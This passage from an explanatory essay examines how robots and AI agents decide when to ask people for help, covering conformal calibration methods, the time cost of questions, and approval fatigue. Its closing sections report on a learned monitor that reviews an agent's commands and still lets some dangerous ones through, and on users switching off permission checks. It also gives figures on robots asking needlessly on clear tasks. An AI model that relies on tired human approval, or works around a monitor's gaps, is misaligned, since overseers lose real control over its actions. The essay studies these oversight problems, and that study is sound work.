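R2-VLA, the robot system that Liu and colleagues calibrate with Learn then Test, does make that connection. It uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The model never changes after its initial training. At each step, a program finds the four stored demonstrations whose images look most like the current scene and gives them to the model as examples to follow.

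A relevant example doesn't guarantee a good movement. In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. The program retrieved demonstrations of this same task, but the model still moved the bowl away from the cabinet. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to predict how far the model's next movement will be from the expert's. They deliberately included misleading examples in its training, such as a demonstration from the same scene with a different goal. The robot asks when the predicted error exceeds a threshold.

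The predicted error of a single movement is a poor predictor of whether the whole task will succeed, so the program tests thresholds on complete tasks. The robot carries out 200 calibration tasks from start to finish with each of ten candidate thresholds, asking the expert whenever the threshold requires it. Among the thresholds that pass the test, the program uses the one that led to the fewest requests.

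The robot has to repeat the tasks for every threshold because asking changes what happens next. A stricter threshold can lead to fewer requests if an early correction prevents later problems.

Liu and colleagues tested three models on four groups of simulated tasks and set a target success rate for each of the 12 combinations. R2-VLA met the target in 11 and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. The targets for long tasks were only 35 or 40%, because the models rarely completed those tasks without help.

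With the π0-FAST model, help raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%. The robot asked on 49% of steps. The same amount of help at random moments raised success only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time.

To pass the calibration test, a threshold needs a success rate above the target. For an 80% target at 95% certainty, with ten candidate thresholds, a threshold passes only if at most 25 of the 200 calibration tasks fail, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the evaluation, π0-FAST reached between 79% and 83% on the three groups with that target. The same calculation for the other targets gives a similar gap in 11 of the 12 combinations. This suggests that the evaluation tasks were harder than the calibration tasks, and that the robot met most targets because the test left a margin.

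The "expert" in all these experiments was another trained policy in the same simulation. Its training demonstrations included those set aside for evaluation, and it answered instantly at every step. A person could not take over half of a robot's movements in this way, and would make different mistakes.

### What happens over several rounds

Each time the robot asks for help, R2-VLA records the situation and the expert's movement in it. It adds these corrections to the memory at the end of the round, then repeats the whole calibration on fresh tasks before the next round begins.

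Over successive rounds with π0-FAST, the system asked a person for help on a smaller share of steps and its success rate rose in all four groups of tasks, while the targets stayed the same. After the first update to the memory, the success rate met or exceeded the target in every round. The threshold changed differently across groups, so loosening it by a fixed amount each round would not have worked.

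The guarantee covers all rounds together. If the user accepts a 5% risk that any round fails to meet its target, and there are five rounds, each round's calibration can carry only a 1% risk. Each additional planned round makes the test a little stricter, so a threshold that would pass if there were only one round may fail.

### Why learning invalidates the old threshold

A threshold is specific to one system's scores. Adding an example to the memory changes which examples the model receives, which changes its movements and predicted errors even though its parameters stay the same.

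Suppose one member of a family answers "the top drawer" when the robot asks where the soda goes, and the robot stores this answer. The model's confidence in the top drawer then rises from 0.45 to 0.90 in every later kitchen scene that looks similar. The robot now puts the soda in the right place for this person without asking, but it also stops asking someone who keeps soda in the bottom drawer, and puts the can in the wrong place. Whether coverage has risen or fallen depends on how often each of them gives instructions, which the old calibration scores don't measure.

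The stored answers can't serve as the new calibration set. Once the drawer example is in the memory, the model will score well on it because the memory contains the answer. A threshold based on those scores would be too low for new tasks. The system can therefore use each answer to teach the model or to help set the threshold, but using the same answer for both breaks exchangeability.

Fresh calibration after every update is a lot of work. With ten thresholds and 200 tasks, it takes up to 2,000 complete task runs, which is practical in a simulator but not in a household. Reusing the old tasks with the new memory would reduce the labelling, but the robot would still have to repeat them, and the guarantee for several rounds requires new tasks.

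Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, kept the first threshold throughout training. They measure how unfamiliar the robot's current state is by its distance from the fifth-nearest state that an expert has already labelled, and the program requests a label when that distance exceeds the threshold. They acknowledge that the coverage guarantee stops holding as the robot learns, because the states it visits are no longer exchangeable with the calibration states.

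They kept the threshold because recalibrating would have stopped the questions from decreasing. Calibration sets the threshold to mark a fixed share of the visited states as unfamiliar, so a new calibration would have marked the same share again, however much the robot had learned. With the old threshold, the robot asked less as it gathered more labelled states near the ones it visited. At the setting they used, it would have asked about 93 to 95% of the states that the initial policy visited. Over the whole of training, the number of states the robot asked about was 3%, 28% and 37% of DAgger's in three simulated control tasks. On average, its best performance matched or exceeded that of the expert, which here too was a trained program.

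R2-VLA can recalibrate and still ask less, because its threshold limits the share of failed tasks. If the memory makes failures rarer, a threshold that triggers fewer questions can pass the test. KnowNo can also recalibrate and ask less, because a better model gives smaller prediction sets at the same coverage.

### Errors that nobody asks about

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that adding corrections to the training data helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. A robot that collects corrections only when it is uncertain will miss the failures in which it is confident.

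In the new home, none of the 30 answers concerned the 25 tasks that the robot got wrong. Training on those answers could make the ambiguous tasks clear but leave the 25 errors uncorrected. The help rate would then fall from 30% to zero, which would look like progress, but the robot would still put things in the wrong drawer.

Fresh calibration protects R2-VLA from part of this problem. If the error predictor misses a kind of mistake, calibration tasks with that mistake fail, and the program either chooses a stricter threshold or finds that none passes. But the memory still grows only where the predicted error is high. If the predictor gives a wrong movement a low error, no threshold in use triggers a request, so no correction enters the memory.

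*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the most difficult case, in which a system either acts or asks and never learns whether its actions were right. The proposed solution is to ask at random, regardless of confidence. The system uses each answer to check which of several candidate thresholds would have kept the right option, and gradually shifts toward those that do so with small sets. In the new home, asking about a random 10% of the tasks the robot would otherwise do alone would produce seven answers per 100 tasks, two or three of which would reveal a confident error.

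The method asks about a share of tasks equal to 1 divided by the cube root of T, the number of tasks. For 1,000 tasks that is 10%, and for a million it is 1%. The coverage guarantee is weak when there are few tasks. With six candidate thresholds and a setting of 90%, the method guarantees average coverage of 53% over 1,000 tasks and 86% over a million. Part of the shortfall comes from counting every question as a miss. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of tasks is fixed in advance, but a robot's actions affect what it has to do next.

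Measured coverage was higher than these limits. In one test, a small language model sorted requests to a chatbot into a safe category and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy fell from 79% on ordinary requests to 59% on requests rewritten to disguise their purpose. Skalse and colleagues' method received the right label for only about 5% of the requests, but its coverage stayed above the guaranteed level on both ordinary and disguised requests. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, reached the same coverage with somewhat smaller sets.

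Skalse and colleagues prove that if the tasks can follow any pattern whatsoever, choosing when to ask, for instance by asking only in doubtful cases, can't improve on the guarantee that random questions give. In practice tasks do have patterns, and a robot could ask when it is in doubt and occasionally when it isn't. People can also interrupt a robot when they see it going wrong, a method called HG-DAgger that *Physical AI* describes. But someone who steps in only after noticing a mistake produces answers that are nearly all misses, and intermittent quantile tracking corrects for this only if the program has the probability that the person would step in.

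### Learning an aim or copying an action

The cup experiment comes closest to showing that people can teach a system to pursue a different aim. When the expert wanted the cup somewhere else, the robot began to ask more often, and after retraining it moved toward the new place. But the model learned only which movement the expert makes in each position. The program cannot distinguish an expert who has changed their mind from a robot that moves badly, because both appear as a distance between the expert's movement and the robot's.

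Whether a robot has learned the reason for a correction or only the movement matters when the situation changes. Suppose the expert moved a cup because it was too close to the edge of the table. A robot that had learned this reason would also keep a vase away from the edge, and would choose another place if someone turned the table around, while a robot that had learned only the movement would do neither. To find out which it had learned, researchers would have to correct the robot in one situation and test it in another where the same reason calls for a different action. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed the expert's path in the task it had practised. Their program also kept only the 300 most recent training examples, so the old behaviour disappeared partly because the program had deleted the examples of it.

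R2-VLA is even less of a test of whether a system can learn a person's aims. The written instruction sets the goal that both the robot and the expert pursue, and the corrections supply skill that the robot lacks. If the user's wishes changed while the instruction stayed the same, the error predictor would still compare the robot with the earlier expert, so it could predict a small error and let the robot continue. Calibration would reveal the problem only if someone judged the new calibration tasks by the new wishes.

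Both experiments therefore show robots learning that their actions differ from an expert's. In both, an answer is a movement, which can't convey a reason such as "metal is dangerous in a microwave". A robot that learned only to pick up the plastic bowl could still microwave a metal plate.

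## What does asking cost, and can the questions be reduced?

Each question delays the task and takes someone's time and attention away from other work, whether or not the system learns from the answer. Someone also has to label the calibration cases before the first question, and the program may need extra computation to score the options. Some tasks end in an unnecessary halt.

The rules for answering cause unneeded halts. In KnowNo, a person can name another action only if the prediction set contains "an option not listed here". If it doesn't, and none of the listed options suits, the person has to stop the robot. In the two-bowl scene with ε at 0.30, the set was empty, so the task would end, although the person could have settled it by saying "the plastic one". A system that accepts a free-form answer to every question avoids such halts if it can turn the answer into an action.

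### A time budget for one robot

In KnowNo's kitchen tests, the robot asked about 67% of tasks and failed at 24%. Those figures are enough for a rough budget of the person's time, with three assumptions. Giving the instruction takes 5 seconds. Each question takes 30 seconds, 10 to read and answer it and 20 to get back to what the person was doing. After a failure, the person does the task by hand, which takes T seconds. The average per task is then

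5 + 0.67 × 30 + 0.24 × T = 25.1 + 0.24T seconds.

A robot that never asks failed at 49% of the same tasks, so it costs the person 5 + 0.49T seconds.

| Task by hand | With a robot that asks | With a robot that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 28 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 minute | 40 seconds | 34 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 97 seconds | 152 seconds |

Asking takes longer than doing the task by hand if the task takes a person less than about 33 seconds. Most people can put a can in a drawer, a typical task in these tests, in less time than that. If the person loses no time getting back to work after a question, the threshold falls to about 15 seconds.

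Compared with never asking, the questions save time only if a failure takes the person more than about 80 seconds to deal with. A misplaced can takes much less and a ruined microwave much more, so the same help rate can waste time on one kind of task and be well worth it on another. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of asking, because some of the failures that remain are harmless halts.

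Asking takes more of a person's time when a job has several steps. When the robot arm sorted three toy foods, it asked for help on 58% of steps. If each item takes one step, that is 1.7 questions per job, or about 52 seconds of the person's time for a job they could do by hand in perhaps 15 seconds.

Asking also delays the task. If the owner is in another room and takes five minutes to notice each question, the average kitchen task finishes more than three minutes late, even though the owner spends no extra time on it. This delay hardly matters for tidying, but it matters when there is a pan on the stove.

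### Labelling and computation

KnowNo's 400 calibration examples took 13.5 seconds each to label for single decisions and 36 seconds each for jobs with several steps. If a robot saves its owner 30 seconds per task, it has to complete 180 tasks to make up the labelling time for single decisions and 480 for the longer jobs. Every recalibration after a move or a model update adds more labelling time.

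Extra computation takes none of the person's time directly, but it slows every decision, including those that lead to no question. KnowNo's developers tried an ensemble that needs 20 passes through the model. If one pass takes half a second, the ensemble adds almost ten seconds to each step. Running the passes in parallel removes most of the delay but not the expense. The extra computation can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough questions, since each one takes 30 seconds of a person's time in the budget above.

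### Why small sets don't mean few questions

A set of two options leads to a question just as a set of four does, so the average size of the sets is a poor guide to the number of questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) suggests that robots using conformal prediction need the least human help because it keeps the sets as small as possible, but the smallest sets don't necessarily lead to the fewest questions, even when the model's confidences are perfect.

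Suppose a robot has five options for each of 100 tasks, and its confidences are true probabilities. In 60 clear tasks, the top option has 0.80, the next has 0.18, and the other three share 0.02. In 40 vague tasks, the confidences are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. If the user wants 85% coverage, a single cut-off on confidence has to fall to 0.18, which leaves two options in every set, so the robot asks about every task. The robot could also meet the target by acting on its top option in the clear tasks and asking only in the vague ones, where it would show the person all five options.

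| Rule | Average set size | Coverage | Questions | Tasks halted | Wrong actions without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all options | 2.0 | 87% | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| Act on clear tasks, show everything on vague ones | 2.6 | 88% | 40 | 0 | 12 |

The rule with larger sets asks fewer than half as many questions. The KnowNo paper notes the difference and suggests maximising the number of singletons as future work. The singleton-optimised score described earlier does this.

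The last two columns show what the person gives up for fewer questions. When the system asks on every task, each miss ends in a halt, but when it asks only 40 questions, almost as many misses become actions that nobody checks. A developer who counts only questions would prefer the second rule even in a kitchen where a wrong action starts a fire. The second rule also gives the person longer lists to read, though less often.

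Both rules use the model's confidences as they are. A model that is better at telling clear tasks from vague ones can reduce the number of questions without shifting more of the misses to actions that no person checks.

### Reasoning from stored examples

Liang and colleagues tried to improve the confidences by having the model reason about each task before it scored the options.

1. The language model writes candidate options for a batch of practice tasks, and a person marks which ones are valid.
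2. The model writes an explanation of why those options are valid, and a program stores it with the task.
3. For a new task, the program finds the three stored tasks with the most similar instructions and puts them into the prompt.
4. The model writes options and an explanation for the new task, then gives its confidence in each option.
5. Calibration and the rule for asking work as in KnowNo, with the explanations included in the calibration cases.

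The person's marks matter because a model that explains its own guesses without them can store mistakes. In the comparison, methods that retrieved explanations written without human marks did little better than simple prompting.

If the reasoning helps, the model assigns more confidence to the right options in the calibration set, and the cut-off for new tasks rises. Options with low confidence then drop out of the prediction sets. The researchers tested this on 200 safety-focused kitchen tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and a target of 85%.

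| Measure | KnowNo | Stored examples, calibrated | Stored examples, no calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a question | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Clear tasks with a question (over-asking) | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Sets with exactly the valid options | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |
| Sets with an unsafe option | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe action without asking | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Error rate when acting alone | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
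| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |

The help rate fell by less than a fifth, but over-asking fell by seven eighths. Many of the instructions were ambiguous, and even the version that never over-asked still asked for help on about two thirds of the tasks. Lowering the help rate much further would therefore have removed questions that the robot needed to ask.

The method was no safer when the robot acted alone. Unsafe actions without a question rose from 1.0% to 1.5% of tasks, but that is a change from two tasks to three and could easily be chance. The robot asked fewer questions, acting alone on 37% of tasks instead of 22.5%, and a smaller share of its unassisted actions were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives about eight wrong unassisted actions per 100 tasks with either method.

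The uncalibrated version did best on nearly every measure. It names the valid options, and the user can't set a success rate or rely on one. Its advantage in success is partly because the calibrated version only had to reach a target of 85%, but that doesn't explain why calibrated sets so often held the wrong mix of options. Liang and colleagues point out that their calibration treats the options as mutually exclusive, which doesn't suit an instruction that fits two bowls equally well. They tried a version that allows several right options, but it produced very cautious sets.

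The stored examples also need labels. The main tests used 400, in addition to the 400 for calibration, though about 100 gave satisfactory results.

### Training the model to leave fewer rivals

CoFineLLM, the finetuning method described earlier, changes the model itself. Wang and colleagues train the model with a penalty that disappears when a set shrinks from two options to one. Shrinking a set from four options to three reduces the penalty only if it also weakens the strongest wrong action.

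The CoFineLLM paper trains Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, to choose among six actions in a simulated grid world. Before training, the model put all six actions in every prediction set, so it asked for help on every step. The table compares ordinary finetuning with CoFineLLM. The last row shows the test with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars.

| Target | Steps with a question, ordinary | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without a question, ordinary | Missions without a question, CoFineLLM |
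|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76% | 92% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41% | 50% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38% | 38% |
| 95%, new objects | 11.7% | 6.0% | 59% | 72% |

Ordinary finetuning reduced questions by far the most, from 100% of steps to 12.7% at the 95% target. Most of the questions had arisen because the model had not learned how to do the task. The special penalty removed about a quarter of the remaining questions but shrank the average set by only 2.5%, from 1.138 options to 1.109, so the change in set size greatly understates the penalty's effect on how often the model asks.

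The reduction in questions shrinks as the user sets a higher target, from almost three quarters at 85% to about 7% at 96%. At 95%, half the missions still contained at least one question.

With the new objects, the penalty nearly halved the number of questions, and the share of correct plans rose from 95.1% to 98.1%, a difference of about two missions in 80.

Wang and colleagues also tried an older training objective, developed for image classifiers, that penalises every extra option. The model learned nothing and kept asking on every step. Before training, it was confident and wrong, and small changes to its parameters barely changed the penalty, so the penalty gave no useful signal for training. The older objective also lacked the usual term that rewards correct answers, so this result doesn't show that aiming for singletons is better than aiming for small sets.

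Training used 4,000 missions with known plans and another 400 to update the threshold along the way. A program can supply such plans in a grid world, but a person would need 40 hours to label 4,000 household jobs at KnowNo's pace.

### A learned trigger without a guarantee

Another approach is to train a separate network to detect when the robot needs help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) does this for π0-FAST, one of the models behind R2-VLA. π0-FAST outputs each movement as a string of tokens. INSIGHT measures the uncertainty of every token in four ways, and a network uses the whole sequence to determine whether the robot asks for help. The network has about 300,000 parameters, so it adds little computation.

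In recordings of a robot arm in a toy kitchen, an expert marked every step where the movement didn't advance the task. The researchers trained INSIGHT on these labels and compared it with a conformal threshold on a single uncertainty score per step. They calibrated the threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

| Trigger, tested on familiar tasks | Needed requests it made | Requests that were needed | Accuracy over all steps |
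|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, labels for every step | 78% | 80% | 89% |
| INSIGHT, labels for whole episodes | 19% | 85% | 76% |
| Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% | 48% |

The conformal threshold caught 82% of the steps that needed help, which kept its misses within the required limit. But it made about two needless requests for every useful one, whereas INSIGHT with full labels made one needless request for every four useful ones. INSIGHT missed 22% of the steps that needed help, slightly more than that limit, and its user could not set a limit beforehand.

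Labelling every step is slow and partly a matter of opinion. Recording only whether each run succeeded takes far less work, but a network trained on those outcomes missed four out of five steps that needed help. It rarely interrupted successful runs and tended to ask for help late in failing ones.

Every method did worse when the researchers moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones. In these tests, INSIGHT and the conformal threshold had similar F1 scores on labels for single steps. F1 is a measure that combines missed and needless requests.

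The comparison is between a more informative signal and a less informative one. Conformal prediction works with any score, so a developer could calibrate INSIGHT's output on fresh cases and get both its better decisions about when to ask and a limit on missed requests. R2-VLA similarly calibrates a learned error predictor on whole tasks.

### Asking only when the answer would help

A robot can be unsure about something a person can't settle, or unsure which of two drinks to choose when the person likes both equally. Asking in such cases burdens the person as much as any other question but doesn't improve the result. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that minimises the number of requests while limiting missed support, the share of cases where help would have improved the result but the agent acted alone.

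They prove that the best rule is to ask when the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold. Since nobody knows this probability, a program estimates it from past requests and adjusts the threshold as it goes. Like the method of Skalse and colleagues, it also asks at random, here in a fraction of the cases below the threshold.

The researchers compared this with letting a language model decide for itself when to ask, using three models on medical diagnosis, database questions, household plans and mathematics. For each combination of model and task, they set the limit to the rate at which the model had missed useful help when deciding for itself. A version that learned from the text of the request asked less often than the model did in all 12 combinations. A version that used only the model's stated confidence was unreliable and sometimes asked much more often than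 the model did alone.

The formal guarantee is weak until the system has seen many cases. With random questions in 10% of cases and a step size of 0.1, the guarantee (at 95% certainty) still allows the missed-support rate to be 68 percentage points above the limit after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered. After 100,000 such cases, it allows six points. In the tests, the rate settled near the limit much sooner. The help in those tests came from hidden parts of the datasets, database queries and a stronger model, so no one was interrupted. The method treats every request as equally burdensome, whether it takes a second or an hour.

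### How people respond to frequent requests

The budget so far assumes that people answer the tenth question as carefully as the first. The best evidence against this comes from coding agents, which can ask permission dozens of times in a working session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

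A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Once per session, the program replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

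The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product. Fatigue could explain the decline within sessions, but so could a reasonable expectation, after 50 harmless commands, that the next one will be harmless too. Either way, the person is least likely to notice a dangerous command after a long run of safe ones.

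By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. This suggests that people still engage with a request when it concerns what they want, although part of the gap exists because a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

Many users get rid of the questions. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users had rules that permitted almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that people give the agent more autonomy as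 they gain experience.

The evidence on delay is weaker. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode, in which a program reviews commands in place of the person, submit about 25% more code changes for review. Those customers chose to adopt it and may already have been more productive or enthusiastic. The figure also doesn't measure the time lost to each prompt.

Like INSIGHT, the reviewing program is a learned trigger with no conformal guarantee. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding their judgement would have raised the total to just 943. In an earlier test, the program missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route before it asks the user. Anthropic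 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### From lost time to lost reliability

A stricter setting can make the robot less reliable if the extra questions make the person less attentive. As shown earlier, the success rate is the coverage minus the share of tasks in which the set contains the right option but the person chooses wrongly. Suppose that with ε at 0.10 the person gets a usable question on 30% of tasks and answers 95% of them correctly. The success rate is 0.90 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 88.5%. The user then lowers ε to 0.05. Usable questions rise to 65% of tasks, and the person, now tired of them, answers only 85% correctly. The success rate falls to 0.95 − 0.15 × 0.65 = 85.3%.

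People may answer a question with several options more attentively than a request for permission, since "yes" doesn't answer "which bowl?". But if the robot lists the most likely option first, a person can pick it without reading. The robot then acts on its best guess, as it could have done without asking.

Asking about fewer commands can therefore stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. If it asks about every command and the person notices 5% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did late in their sessions, the person stops 0.5 on average. If it asks about only 100 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the person notices 17% of those, as the testers did early on, the person stops about 1.4. Most of the dangerous commands still run in both cases, so actions that can't be undone need a safeguard other than a tired person's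 approval.
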